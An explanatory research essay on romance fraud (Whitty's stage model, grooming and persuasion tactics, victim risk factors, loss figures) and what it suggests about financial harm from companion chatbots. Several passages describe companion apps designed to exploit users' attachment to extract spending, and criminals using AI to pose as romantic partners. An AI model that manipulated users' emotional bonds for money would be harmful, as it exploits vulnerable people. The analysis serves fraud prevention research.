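# What romance fraud research can teach about preventing financial harm from companion chatbots

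## What are romance fraud and companion chatbots, and why compare them?

Romance fraud, also called a romance scam, is the crime of obtaining money by faking a romantic or close relationship. The fraudster typically meets the victim on social media or a dating site, builds trust behind a false profile, and then asks for money for a visa, an operation or a plane ticket. A companion chatbot is an AI system that someone uses for an ongoing friendship or romance. The company behind it may sell subscriptions, extra features and virtual money, and some users are harmed by what they spend. In both cases, a person pays because of a bond with the fraudster or the chatbot. Banks and regulators have spent years learning how to interrupt such payments when a criminal is behind them, but it is much less clear whether that experience is useful when there is no criminal.

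### The vocabulary of the fraud

Romance fraud can involve a false friendship instead of a romance, according to *Banks need to help 'break the spell' of romance scams* by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms. The FCA found that 85% of cases start online.

Grooming is the period in which a fraudster builds trust and dependence before asking for money. A fraud specialist at the bank TSB, cited by FF News, says it often lasts several months. One tactic is "love bombing", which DIGIT, drawing on police intelligence, describes as overwhelming the victim with affection to create dependency. The fraudster then asks for money repeatedly. Romance cases involve an average of 9.7 payments, the most of the eight scam types tracked in the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* by UK Finance, the trade body for British banks.

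Romance baiting is romance fraud that steers the victim into a fake investment instead of asking for gifts or help. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, describes a relationship that builds over time until one day the conversation turns to money and the new friend offers to help the victim invest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Brits Lose £106m to Romance Fraud in a Year* explains that the people running these schemes are often trafficking victims forced to work in scam compounds in southeast Asia.

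When the victim pays by bank transfer, romance fraud is also authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the fraudster deceives victims into making the transfer themselves. In unauthorised fraud, a third party moves the money without the account holder's approval. APP fraud cost UK customers £576.4m in 2025, and romance fraud made up about 7% of that. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports £316m of APP losses in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier.

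UK Finance also distinguishes APP fraud by whether the money reaches the payee the victim intended. In some cases, the victim means to pay someone such as a solicitor, and a criminal diverts the money to another account. Checking the name on the account can catch this. In romance fraud, the victim means to pay the person who receives the money, but is wrong about who that person is or what the money is for. UK Finance observes that in investment scams, customers who believe in the payee are likely to go ahead whatever the warning says. The same reasoning applies to romance fraud and to companion subscriptions, where the money also goes where the user intends.

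### Who can see a payment, and who can stop it

Before a bank transfer goes through, the customer's bank can see the amount, the receiving account and the customer's past payments, so it can add payment friction, meaning a deliberate delay, question or extra step. UK rules also require banks to refund many victims of APP fraud, for transfers of up to £85,000 between UK accounts. With a card payment, the card issuer sees the merchant and the amount, and can decline the charge or reverse it after a dispute. UK banks give refunds in almost all cases where a thief used the card, but a customer who chose the purchase and received it has a much weaker claim. With an app-store purchase, the user pays Apple or Google, and the bank sees a charge from the store with little detail about what the user bought. The store can see the app and the item, and can refuse or refund the sale. Only the company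 running the chatbot can see the conversation that came before the purchase.

### Companion apps and general assistants

*Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI companion as an application that prompts users to engage with it in an emotionally meaningful way, often with a lot of personalisation. ("Parasocial" describes a one-sided relationship, like a fan's with a celebrity.) This definition covers two kinds of product. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, are sold specifically to provide a companion chatbot. They rely heavily on anthropomorphic design, which makes software seem to have feelings, memories or a life of its own. General assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have other purposes, but some people form companion-like relationships with them. Their makers say this is rare, according to Axios' *AI companions are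 filling the human connection gaps*.

It is hard to establish how rare this is. Qian and colleagues estimate that between 3.4% and 39.8% of general assistant use involves building such a relationship. The range is so wide because the two figures come from studies that used different categories. The low figure, from Anthropic's data, counts companionship, roleplay and emotional conversation, while the high one, from OpenAI's, also includes small talk. Neither figure measures how many people treat an assistant as a partner.

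People who use chatbots for companionship don't always become attached to them. Axios cites a survey in the US and UK in which nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had some experience of using chatbots for companionship. Fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate. If attachment is what puts money at risk, far fewer people are at risk than use these chatbots.

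### Three situations that look alike

A criminal can use AI to pose as a person, which is ordinary romance fraud with better tools. UK fraud reports in which the victim identified AI as a factor rose from 193 in 2024/25 to 956 in 2025/26, and losses rose from £1.2m to £9.6m, according to the City of London Police, the lead force for fraud. Those figures cover every type of fraud, and fake investments account for the largest share. Security Point Break (2026) summarises the FBI's data for 2025, in which complaints mentioning AI involved $893.3m in losses. Confidence and romance fraud accounted for a little over $19m of that, or about 2% of all confidence and romance losses reported to the FBI that year. The true share is probably higher, because victims can only report AI they noticed.

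A company can also design a companion chatbot to extract money. This may involve no false identity, since the user knows that the partner is software, but the design still exploits the user's bond with it. These techniques are usually called dark patterns, which are interface designs that benefit the company at the user's expense, whether or not anyone intended that.

A user can also lose money through their bond with a chatbot even though nobody set out to defraud them. The lessons of fraud research are most uncertain for this kind of loss, which is called unintended financial harm. Qian and colleagues note that users may feel compelled to reciprocate with time, energy or money, even though the software cannot benefit from any of it. For example, someone might keep up a subscription they cannot afford because cancelling would feel like abandoning a friend.

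Extractive design is hard to separate from unintended harm in practice. Many companion platforms charge for explicit content or unlimited interactions, and some sell virtual currency to spend inside the app. Qian and colleagues found that some also pay the creators of popular characters according to measures such as the number of messages users send. This rewards creators for making characters that keep people talking, even if nobody at the company considered the effect on users' finances. Criminal use of AI is less central to the problem, but it provides useful evidence on whether machine-generated affection can persuade people to pay.

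### How much money is involved

UK victims reported losing more than £106m to romance fraud in 2024/25, an average of £11,222 each. Newer totals differ, mostly because each body counts something different. City of London Police's *Romance fraud costs UK victims £102 million as cases rise sharply* gives the police total for 2025, and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) publishes one of the two main US totals. The best available figure for spending on companion apps comes from the analytics firm Appfigures, as reported in BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track*.

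| Source | Period | What it counts | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA, citing police | 2024/25 | UK romance fraud reports | over £106m | £11,222 per victim |
| City of London Police | 2025 | UK romance fraud reports | over £102m | £9,500 per victim |
| UK Finance | 2025 | Romance cases confirmed by UK banks | £39.2m | about £6,200 per case |
| FTC | 2025 | US romance fraud reports | $1.48bn | $2,020 per person |
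| IC3 | 2025 | US confidence and romance complaints | $929m | not given |
| BusinessGhana, citing Appfigures | all years to July 2025 | Worldwide spending in companion apps | $221m | about $1 per download |

The police total for 2025 is more than twice the banks' total. This is probably partly because UK Finance counts only authorised transfers from its members' accounts, whereas victims can also tell the police about gift cards and cryptocurrency. Romance baiting makes the totals harder to compare, since a bank may well record it as investment fraud.

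The FTC's alert gives total American losses as $1.48 million, which must be a slip for billion. Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* cites FTC data showing losses of $1.16 billion from 55,604 complaints in the first nine months of 2025 alone. That is nearly $21,000 per complaint, about ten times the $2,020 "per person" in the alert, which is almost certainly a median. A minority of victims lose enormous sums, which raises the mean far above the typical loss. The British averages are means, so they are very likely well above the typical loss too.

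All of these figures are undercounts. In a statement published by the ROCU Network, which represents regional organised crime units, police describe romance fraud as heavily underreported.

Appfigures counted 220 million downloads of companion apps by July 2025, 60 million of them in the first half of that year. Revenue was 64% higher than in the same period of 2024, and the top 10% of apps earned 89% of it. Usage has grown since. A Chinese market analysis, *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026), puts one companion app, Talkie, above 30 million monthly users in July 2026. It also puts ChatGPT's revenue from in-app purchases at more than $200m in one month, roughly what all companion apps together had earned up to the previous summer. Nobody knows how much of that ChatGPT revenue comes from people who are attached to the chatbot. Qian and colleagues estimate that companion-like use of general assistants brings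 in between $164m and $1.8bn a year. The range is so wide because the companies disclose little.

The $221m figure doesn't show that companion chatbots are a smaller problem than romance fraud, because it measures something different from the fraud totals. The fraud figures are reported losses, where victims got nothing real for their money and want it back. The Appfigures number is gross sales, which include payments from customers who enjoyed a month of conversation and didn't regret it. Nobody has worked out what share of that spending did harm, and the number leaves out whatever users pay on companion websites instead of through app stores. The average of a dollar per download could also hide severe losses, since across 220 million downloads it would be much the same whether or not a few thousand people had ruined themselves financially.

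Romance fraud and companion chatbots are worth comparing because attachment may weaken financial judgement in both. The FCA describes romance fraud victims as "under the spell" of the fraudster and reluctant to accept what is happening to them. If attachment has this effect, protections built for fraud victims might also protect companion users. These include warnings, delays, account limits, refunds and support against repeat victimisation, where a fraudster takes money from someone whose earlier fraud has ended or come to light. Some work by exposing a lie, as when a bank tells a customer that the soldier asking for cryptocurrency does not exist. Most companion users already know their partner is not a real person. "We're lonely, not stupid," Sara Megan Kay, who has a Replika husband, told Axios. Kay would learn nothing from a warning that he is not real, but a spending limit does not depend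 on the user having been deceived.

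## How does romance fraud lead a person from first contact to repeated payment?

Romance fraudsters build a relationship in which paying seems reasonable, then present each payment as removing the last obstacle to the couple being together. Monica Whitty's *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model* (2013), the best-known account of how they do this, divides the fraud into seven stages. *What do we know about online romance fraud studies?* (Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 26 studies and found that Whitty's model was the dominant framework.

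Whitty built the model on long interviews with 20 victims, 14 women and six men, aged 38 to 71. Sixteen had lost between £300 and £240,000. The other four had lost no money but still felt they were victims. Some came to Whitty through the Serious Organised Crime Agency, a British law enforcement body of the time, and others volunteered after taking part in a survey. Interviews with 20 people recruited this way can show how the fraud unfolds, but not how common each part is. *Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam* (2015), which Whitty wrote earlier but published later, describes five stages. It appears to use the same interviews, along with 200 posts from a support website and an interview with an officer who had spent four years investigating these cases.

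### The seven stages

The model starts before the fraudster appears, with a victim who is "motivated to find the ideal partner". All 20 interviewees had hoped to meet that partner on a dating site. Some had been single for years, and others had recently left a relationship.

The fraudster then presents the victim with "the ideal profile", usually using stolen photographs. A typical male persona is a widowed businessman or army officer with a child, and a typical female one is a much younger woman in a low-paid job. The profiles often give few details, which lets victims read into them the person they were hoping for. Many victims admitted that someone so attractive would be unlikely to choose them in ordinary life, but thought it was possible.

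Whitty's third stage, the "grooming process", largely determines whether the victim will pay. The fraudster declares love within a week or two and moves the conversation from the dating site to email and instant messaging. The fraudster then writes every morning and evening until the messages are part of the victim's routine. Genuine online daters usually try to meet within weeks, but the fraudster claims to be abroad, so the two can write to each other for months without meeting. Towards the end of this stage, the fraudster may ask for a small gift, such as perfume or a mobile phone, to test whether the victim will comply.

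In "the sting", the fraudster asks for money. Most of the fraudsters in Whitty's sample began with a small sum. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. People who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one, partly because they want to be consistent. Others presented a crisis straight away. While planning a life in France with a man, a woman whom Whitty calls Fiona had told him how much money she had. After about a month, he sent a message begging for help, and she paid him more than £90,000 over a weekend. If a victim refuses to pay, the fraudster goes back to grooming and tries again later.

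In the "continuation of the scam", fraudsters invent new crises or keep making small requests, sometimes for years. They may also use the door-in-the-face technique, asking for far more than the victim will give and then settling for less. A fraudster posing as a woman asked one man for £2,000 for an airfare. When he said he had only half of it, "she" replied that she could find the rest. The payments stop when the victim runs out of money or learns the truth, usually from the police.

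A few victims then went through a stage Whitty calls "sexual abuse". Once they had no money left, the fraudster persuaded them to perform sexual acts in front of a webcam. Whitty reports in the 2013 paper that some fraudsters used the recordings for blackmail, but wrote in the earlier paper that no participant had reported this.

The last stage is "re-victimisation". Most of the victims who learned of the fraud from the police went back to the same fraudster or fell for a new one. One man had fallen victim more than 40 times.

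Knowing about romance fraud did not reliably protect people. One man recognised the fraud and broke off contact after two weeks, when someone claiming to be on a business trip to Nigeria asked him for money. During the interview, it became clear that a second fraudster was deceiving him. This one claimed to live in Romania and had waited more than a year before asking for money, so the man believed the relationship was genuine.

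### Why victims keep paying

Whitty uses the near-win effect, an idea from gambling research, to explain why victims keep paying instead of growing more suspicious each time a payment fails to bring the couple together. A near win is a loss that looks close to a success, such as three lemons and an orange on a slot machine, and it may encourage the gambler to play again. In romance fraud, the prize is usually the meeting. For example, the victim pays for a plane ticket and prepares for the visit, but is then told of an accident on the way to the airport. The victim has lost the money, but the relationship seems closer than ever.

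A woman whom Whitty calls Pam sent money shortly before her partner was due to land in Britain. She dressed for a cocktail party they were meant to attend together, spent £50 getting to the airport, and found nobody there. For people defrauded by one fake partner after another, the near win is the thought that the next one might be real.

Victims may also keep paying because of the sunk cost effect, since stopping would mean accepting that what they had already spent was wasted. It is hard to tell from interviews how much sunk costs and near wins each contribute, because both would lead victims to pay again. Whitty found many stories that fit the near-win pattern, but did not test whether near wins made people pay more.

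Victims often asked for evidence, which makes carelessness a poor explanation for their payments. Fraudsters sent them boarding passes and forged official letters. One victim wondered why an American general would fly from Iraq to Amsterdam on a Nigerian airline, but accepted the fraudster's explanation that a Nigerian ambassador was involved in his work. Whitty attributes such reactions to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting beliefs, which people can reduce by explaining away evidence against the belief they want to keep. Most of the interviewees had dismissed a warning from a friend or relative that they were being duped.

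Some victims also described the relationship as an addiction. Judy, who talked to her fraudster for two hours every night, said she lived for his morning email and worried whenever there was a gap. Whitty acknowledges that the term is disputed but notes that some victims needed more and more contact and felt something like withdrawal when it stopped.

### One fraud from beginning to end

Several of the women Whitty interviewed had fallen for the same story. Their accounts, taken together, show how the stages connect.

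An American soldier in Iraq tells a woman that he loves her, will soon retire, and wants to move to Britain and marry her. He asks her to look after some bags while he prepares to move. This costs her nothing, and she agrees.

A "diplomat" then phones to say that the flight carrying the bags is late, the diplomatic seals on them are about to expire, and someone must pay to renew them. In the earlier paper, Whitty quotes a woman who had an hour and a half to send £2,500 to a man called Jim. She ran to the bank and took out an overdraft, went home for her identity documents, and sent the money from a post office, all within an hour. She had no time to check the story or ask anyone about it.

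The fraudsters tell the victim that her money arrived too late. They say customs officers have X-rayed the bags and found gold and cash, which will be lost unless she pays a much larger sum, in some cases £20,000. After this near win, some women were pursuing the money as well as the man, and a few cared only about the money. The fraudsters then say the soldier has been wounded and needs help with his medical bills. They also told some women that part of the fortune came from illegal activity, which made the women afraid to go to the police in case they incriminated themselves.

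The fraudsters invited some of the women to Ghana to sign for the money. Armed men held them for several days, showed them gold and banknotes, had them sign a form, and let them go. Some then realised it was a fraud, but most went home and kept paying until they had nothing left or the authorities intervened.

A woman called Jane, who is probably the one who rushed to the post office, told Whitty that she had felt close to the diplomat, Jim, and still missed his friendship. She had kept helping the soldier partly because she and Jim seemed to be working together to help him.

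### How fraudsters win trust with words

In Whitty's account, fraudsters gave victims what seemed a safe place to talk, and many victims revealed secrets they had never told a previous partner. Victims often found this therapeutic, and noticed only afterwards that they had disclosed much more than the other person had. The fraudsters' apparent acceptance resembled what the psychologist Carl Rogers called "unconditional positive regard", a therapist's acceptance of a client without judgement, although Whitty does not use the term. But this acceptance had conditions, and some fraudsters became angry or threatened to end the relationship when victims didn't pay. Pam sent the money after her partner broke up with her and then came back.

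Interviews depend on what victims remember, usually after they have learned the truth. Elisabeth Carter's *The Language of Romance Crimes* (2024) instead analyses the messages themselves, using 71 extracts from 30 cases. One couple exchanged more than 88,000 messages in eleven months, about 260 a day.

Carter found that fraudsters prepare their excuses long before they need them, a technique she calls the "set-up". One fraudster, who gives his name as James, mentions early on that he is new to internet dating and would rather write for a while before meeting. This seems harmless at the time, but when the victim later asks to meet, he can refer back to it. Another fraudster, Dan, says he caught his fiancée cheating three weeks before their wedding, which gives him a reason to ask later for proof of trust, such as money.

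The fraudster can also use displays of weakness to draw attention away from his own behaviour. When a woman called Julie asks to take things slowly, her correspondent agrees and adds that he hopes she won't hurt his feelings. The conversation is now about her behaviour. Carter calls this "trauma bombing", where the fraudster raises the emotional stakes to distract the victim from what is going on. A victim who feels responsible for a lonely and injured person may find it hard to refuse him money.

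Some fraudsters warn their victims about fraud. One fraudster, Dan, tells his victim Peggy to be careful because someone on the dating site recently asked him for money. Peggy replies that a man on another site tried to get £10,000 from her for a hospital operation. She recognised that attempt as fraud, and now she and Dan seem to be on the same side.

Carter describes fraudsters who disguise requests for money so well that victims offer it themselves and believe the decision was their own. She criticises public advice about unexpected requests from strangers because, by the time money comes up, the victim does not see the fraudster as a stranger or the request as unexpected.

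These findings are more useful for explaining the fraud than for detecting it. Carter selected extracts from known frauds, and she points out that the early messages follow the conventions of genuine courtship. Many honest people on dating sites are also widowed, nervous about meeting or wary of being hurt. Fraudsters differ in how they later use the information.

### The comparison with domestic abuse

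Coercive control is a pattern of behaviour, such as isolation, surveillance and threats, through which one person dominates another in a close relationship. In a 2018 study of 21 victims, Cassandra Cross, Molly Dragiewicz and Kelly Richards compared romance fraud with domestic abuse, using a list of nine types of psychological mistreatment. According to Lazarus and colleagues, they found eight of the nine, including isolation, degradation, economic abuse and affection that depended on the victim's compliance. These findings cover the whole group, so any one victim may not have suffered all eight.

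A fraudster on another continent has to control the victim through messages. *Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025), a review from Delft University of Technology, collects examples from earlier research. Some fraudsters ask the victim to keep the relationship secret, supposedly to protect it from people who would judge it. Others demand that the victim be constantly available or account for their time offline. Moving the conversation to a private app also prevents the dating site's moderators from monitoring it. When a victim hesitates to pay, the fraudster may stop replying, threaten to leave or threaten self-harm.

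Comparing romance fraudsters to abusive partners shifts attention from the victim's mistakes to the offender's behaviour. Much of the earlier research focused on flaws in the judgement or personality of people who paid. If fraudsters use the same methods as abusive partners, it is less surprising that sensible people comply, and telling them to stop is unlikely to be enough.

### Do the stages happen in order?

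Researchers have proposed many other ways to divide the fraud into steps. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan found ten models, one of which had 16 steps. They combined these with findings from other research, drawing on 50 studies in all, to write a "crime script", a description of everything offenders may do from preparation to aftermath. In *Fake it till you make it*, Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer (2026) used criminal groups' staff training manuals to study romance baiting, the fake-investment form of the fraud.

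| Model | Evidence | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| Whitty, earlier account | 20 victims, 200 online posts, one officer | Profile, grooming, sting, sexual abuse, revelation |
| Whitty, 2013 model | 20 victims | Motivation, ideal profile, grooming, sting, continuation, sexual abuse, re-victimisation |
| Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan | 50 studies | Preparation, target selection, first contact, move to a private channel, grooming, sting, payment, squeeze, aftermath |
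| Asyalı and colleagues | 26 training manuals | Hunting, raising, killing |

Whitty's earlier account gives more detail about payment and describes four patterns. The most common began with small sums and built up to a crisis. Some fraudsters opened with a crisis, and others asked for less after a refusal. The rest made frequent small requests, often for a couple of years, without ever presenting a crisis. A bank that looks only for large, sudden transfers could easily miss this last pattern.

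The Delft script adds the work that victims never see, such as joining a group, learning from a playbook and buying lists of earlier victims. It also treats most actions as optional. Its main contribution is to show that fraudsters can return to earlier stages. A fraudster who meets resistance goes back to grooming, and one who has apparently finished with a victim may select the same person again. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan criticise most earlier models, including Whitty's, for assuming a fixed order. This is a little unfair, since Whitty also describes fraudsters returning to grooming after a refusal, but such returns are central to the script. A victim who has refused to pay once may therefore still be at risk, because the fraudster may respond with renewed affection. When the review appeared, nobody had yet tested the script against court files or offenders' own accounts.

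Asyalı and colleagues come closest to the offenders' own view by studying manuals written for fraudsters. They collected 42 manuals from public Telegram channels and analysed 26, stopping when they found no new tactics. In the "hunting" stage, the manuals tell fraudsters to find out the target's age, job and marital status, and whether the target owns a home and a car. "Raising" means building attachment and a shared dream, preferably an expensive one. If the victim hopes to buy a Honda, one manual advises the fraudster to talk them into a Mercedes or a Porsche that the couple will buy together.

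In the "killing" stage, the victim invests a small amount on a fake platform, sees a profit and is allowed to withdraw it. The victim then deposits larger amounts and can't get them back. The first rewards are real, unlike the near wins in Whitty's interviews, where the reward never arrived. A cautious victim who tests the platform with a small sum therefore gets a reassuring result. In the manuals, fraudsters are also told to insist that the decision belongs to the victim, the same illusion of choice that Carter found in messages.

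Manuals show what fraudsters are told to do, but not whether they do it or whether it works. The researchers interpreted the tactics using seven psychological and communication theories, and they based their explanation of why the tactics succeed on those theories instead of observations of victims.

Lazarus and colleagues criticise Whitty's model more broadly. They argue that Whitty overstates its originality, because it closely resembles advance fee fraud, in which the victim pays small sums in the hope of a much larger one. West African scholars had studied that crime for years, and Whitty cited almost none of them. The story of the diplomat's bags supports this criticism, since its second half is an advance fee fraud carried out through a romantic relationship. Whitty might have learned more from the West African research about how offenders think and justify what they do.

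They also object that the model explains the fraud through the psychology of individual victims and neglects the social conditions that produce offenders. In Ghana, for example, researchers found fraudsters who regarded stealing from Westerners as repayment for slavery and colonial exploitation. This gap is serious for anyone who wants to reduce the number of fraudsters, but it matters less for understanding why a victim keeps paying, which the model explains best.

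Another criticism is that the model relies on victims' experiences and too few detailed case studies. The whole field shares this weakness, as only two of the 26 studies in the review engaged directly and in depth with offenders. The training manuals have since filled part of this gap for romance baiting. They broadly support Whitty's sequence of an appealing persona, a long period of grooming and a small test before the large payments.

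### Losing the money and the relationship

Victims who discover the fraud lose their money and their partner at once, which researchers call the "double hit". Whitty found that some victims were more upset about losing the relationship than the money, even though they had mortgaged their homes to pay the fraudster. Many compared that loss to a death. People who were deceived but paid nothing were often distressed too.

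It isn't clear how many victims feel the loss of the relationship more keenly than the loss of the money. Whitty reports that "some" do. *Mapping Romance Fraud Research*, a systematic review of 41 papers, reports that most do, citing a later study by Whitty and Tom Buchanan. According to Lazarus and colleagues, that study used the same data as Whitty's 2013 paper, so both claims seem to rest largely on the same 20 people.

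The bereavement is unusual because victims had real conversations with an invented person. All of Whitty's interviewees struggled to accept that the person in the photographs had no connection with the messages they had fallen in love with. One woman went looking for the man in the pictures, even though she knew he had not written to her. Others could not believe that the fraudster had felt nothing for them. Many were too ashamed to tell anyone, and those who did often found that family and friends didn't understand, which left some victims with nobody to turn to except the person who had defrauded them.

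Some fraudsters admit the fraud, claim that they fell in love while committing it, and soon ask for money again. Others pose as police officers who have caught the culprit and can return the victim's savings for a fee. *Mapping Romance Fraud Research* identifies denial as one reason these approaches work, because victims who can't accept that the relationship was false are open to a second fraud.

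Repeat victimisation matters for the comparison with companion chatbots because it suggests that attachment can survive the discovery that the partner was not real. However, a victim who pays again has usually been told a new lie, such as that the love was genuine after all or that the money is recoverable. Whitty's interviews show that exposing one deception often fails to end the attachment, but they do not show that people would keep paying without further deception.

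## Who loses money to romance fraud, and can people at risk be picked out in advance?

On average, romance fraud victims differ only modestly from other people who date online. Researchers have linked victimhood to romantic idealism, impulsiveness and middle age, but these traits are too common among people who never lose money to romance fraud to be much use for predicting who will.

### What victims have in common

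In *The online dating romance scam*, Buchanan and Whitty (2013) tested six traits: loneliness, extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset), sensation seeking and romantic beliefs. They gave the same questionnaire to two groups. The first came from a dating company, which emailed more than 250,000 members and got 853 complete replies. Fraudsters had fooled 137 of these people, but only about 20 had lost money. The second group came from a support website for victims. Among the heterosexual people in this group, fraudsters had fooled 325 and had not fooled 42. Of the 325, 211 had lost money.

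In both groups, only romantic beliefs predicted victimhood. The predictive belief was idealisation, the expectation that a partner and a relationship will be nearly perfect. For each extra point on the idealisation scale, the odds of having been fooled by a fraudster were 11% higher in the first group and 25% higher in the second. Buchanan and Whitty converted the larger figure into a standardised difference of 0.12, which is very small, and concluded that the effect was too weak to be much use for prevention.

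This conversion understates the effect because it treats one point on the scale as the whole difference between victims and non-victims. On the dating site, victims scored 11.8 on average and non-victims 10.0, a gap of almost half a standard deviation. But the groups overlap so much that a randomly chosen victim would score higher than a randomly chosen non-victim only about 63% of the time. Idealisation scores also didn't distinguish victims who paid from those who didn't.

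Whitty's *Do You Love Me?* (2018) used a British online panel to compare 200 romance fraud victims with 10,723 people who had never fallen for any mass-marketing fraud. Of the victims, 60% were women and 63% were aged 35 to 54. They were better educated, more trusting and more impulsive than the non-victims, and scored higher on a measure of addictive disposition. They also scored lower on kindness, which Whitty had not expected. Greed and knowledge of cybersecurity made no difference.

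Whitty's model explained about 35% of the variation in victimhood (measured by Nagelkerke R²). On the same measure, the idealisation results from Buchanan and Whitty's earlier study come to roughly 5% and 13%. Whitty tested more traits, but the different comparison groups may also explain part of the gap. The earlier study compared victims with other people who had dated online, drawn from a dating site and a support site. Whitty's panel came from the general public, and many of its members had probably never used a dating site, so some of the traits may describe people who date online rather than victims in particular. This could be why sensation seeking predicted victimhood in the panel but not in the earlier study.

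In *Who can spot an online romance scam?*, Whitty (2019) found that impulsive people were better at telling fake dating profiles from genuine ones. If this finding and the link between impulsiveness and victimhood both hold, impulsiveness may put people at risk later, when the fraudster demands money urgently.

The sex of the typical victim differs between sources. On the dating site, fraudsters had fooled 21% of the men and 13% of the women. On the support site, women made up 72% of those who had lost money, but they were 73% of everyone who answered, so the 72% figure mostly reflects who uses support sites. In British police figures for 2024/25, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, men were slightly more likely to be victims, but women were more likely to lose large sums. Nine of the 124 gay men in the dating-site sample had lost money, the same number as among all 589 heterosexual members,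 although police had assumed that most victims were heterosexual women in middle age or older.

Age is also unhelpful, because the people fraudsters approach or deceive most often don't necessarily lose the most money. AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, commissioned a representative survey of 1,008 older adults in November 2025. Those aged 50 to 64 were more than twice as likely as those over 65 to have met an online suitor who wanted money or pushed cryptocurrency, probably because the younger group spends more time online. But in Britain, people aged 55 to 74 accounted for almost half of the money lost in 2025, according to Wrotham Parish Council's *Stay alert* (2026).

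### Is loneliness a risk factor?

The evidence that lonely people are more likely to fall for romance fraud is weak. Buchanan and Whitty measured loneliness with a 20-question scale and found that it did not independently predict whom fraudsters had fooled in either of their two groups, or which victims on the support site had lost money.

On the support site, people who had lost money had an average loneliness score of 48.7, compared with 44.2 for non-victims, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. Once the researchers accounted for romantic beliefs and the other traits, loneliness no longer predicted which group people were in. The gap itself is also hard to interpret, because the researchers measured loneliness after the fraud, which may have made victims lonelier. Among victims who had lost no money, lonelier people were more distressed.

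Despite these null results, loneliness may put people at risk by leading them to join dating sites in the first place. A comparison between members of a dating site cannot detect that effect.

Other studies do little to settle the question. Whitty's panel survey did not measure loneliness. Cole (2024), in *SCAMMED BY LOVE*, measured it in 31 American victims, who had lost an average of $133,647. The study had no comparison group, so it can show whether lonelier victims lose more, but not whether lonely people are more likely to become victims. *Who Is Next?*, a Japanese study of financial fraud in general, found that loneliness was associated with higher risk among men and younger people, but this may not apply to romance fraud.

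The idea persists partly because researchers cite earlier work loosely. *Online Romance Fraud as a Form of Emotional and Economic Partner Violence* (2025) lists loneliness among the vulnerabilities that fraudsters target, citing Buchanan and Whitty. Fraudsters may well look for lonely people, but Buchanan and Whitty did not find that lonely people were easier to fool.

### Why circumstances may matter more for timing

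Traits change slowly, and someone who idealises partners at 55 probably did so at 45, so idealisation can't explain why a fraud succeeded this year and not ten years ago. A bereavement, a divorce or an illness might explain the timing. A widow may go online to date for the first time in decades, with an insurance payout in her account and nobody at home to question a transfer. Someone housebound has more time to write messages and may be less suspicious of a partner who never suggests meeting.

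*Mental States*, which draws on 18 interviews about various scams, similarly distinguishes the personality, experience and motives that people bring to a fraud from the emotional states and errors of judgement that fraudsters intensify during it.

Some statistical evidence also links people's circumstances to their risk of fraud. *The role of social-psychological factors of victimity on victimization of online fraud*, a Chinese study, found that bad life experiences and low social support predicted victimhood. So did impulsiveness, and victims were younger and less educated than non-victims. But the study covers all online fraud, and it compared people who were already victims with people who weren't, so some victims may have counted the fraud, or the trouble it caused, among their bad experiences.

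None of these studies followed people through a divorce or bereavement to see who lost money afterwards. The claim that people's circumstances affect their risk is therefore based mostly on reasoning and on interviews like Whitty's, in which some victims had recently left a relationship.

### Who is missing from the samples

Only about one in 300 dating-site members who received Buchanan and Whitty's email completed the questionnaire. The many victims who never tell anyone are missing from police figures and support groups. In a survey reported by AARP (2026), 90% of adults said they would report a loss, but 55% of those who had lost money never reported it. Some of the people researchers count as non-victims may also be in the middle of a fraud without knowing it.

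Even when victims take part in research, their personalities are measured after the crime, so the fraud may have affected their answers. Whitty suggests that victims may have scored low on kindness because the fraudster had cut them off from friends and neighbours. Several questions on the kindness scale asked about helping such people. If so, the low scores were a result of the fraud rather than a cause of it. This is less of a problem for the findings on idealisation, since being defrauded seems unlikely to make someone more romantic.

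Lazarus and colleagues found that every victim study in their review used data from rich countries, apart from work in Malaysia. Whitty was an author of nine of the 26 papers they reviewed, so many of the findings come from one research programme.

### Who becomes attached to companion chatbots?

People who use companion chatbots are younger on average than romance fraud victims. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, whose average age was 30. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) analysed a survey of 467 American and British adults who talk to AI socially, for about five and a half hours a week on average. Their average age was 38, and three-quarters used a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

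Most users are not strongly attached to their AI companions. In *Me, myself and AI*, Muldoon and Mullally (2025) found that four in five British adults aged 18 to 24 had tried an AI companion, and about half of those used one regularly. Only a quarter trusted their companion "completely" or "quite a bit".

For *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people in relationships with AI, a sample that comes closer to strongly attached users. Eleven were women, and seven were aged 35 to 44. Six described past trauma, including bereavement, and eight mentioned unprompted that they were autistic or had ADHD. The participants were volunteers from online communities, so we can infer little from the proportions, but the participants are closer in age to fraud victims than the average Character.AI user is.

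| Group | How researchers found them | Age | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud victims, Buchanan and Whitty | Dating site | 48 on average | 45% |
| Fraud victims who lost money, Buchanan and Whitty | Victim support site | 53 on average | 72% |
| Fraud victims, Whitty | Online panel | 63% aged 35–54 | 60% |
| Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues | Online panel | 30 on average | 47% |
| Social users of AI, *Self-Expansion Through AI* | Online survey | 38 on average | about half |
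| People in AI relationships, Lee and colleagues | Online communities | 7 of 13 aged 35–44 | 11 of 13 |

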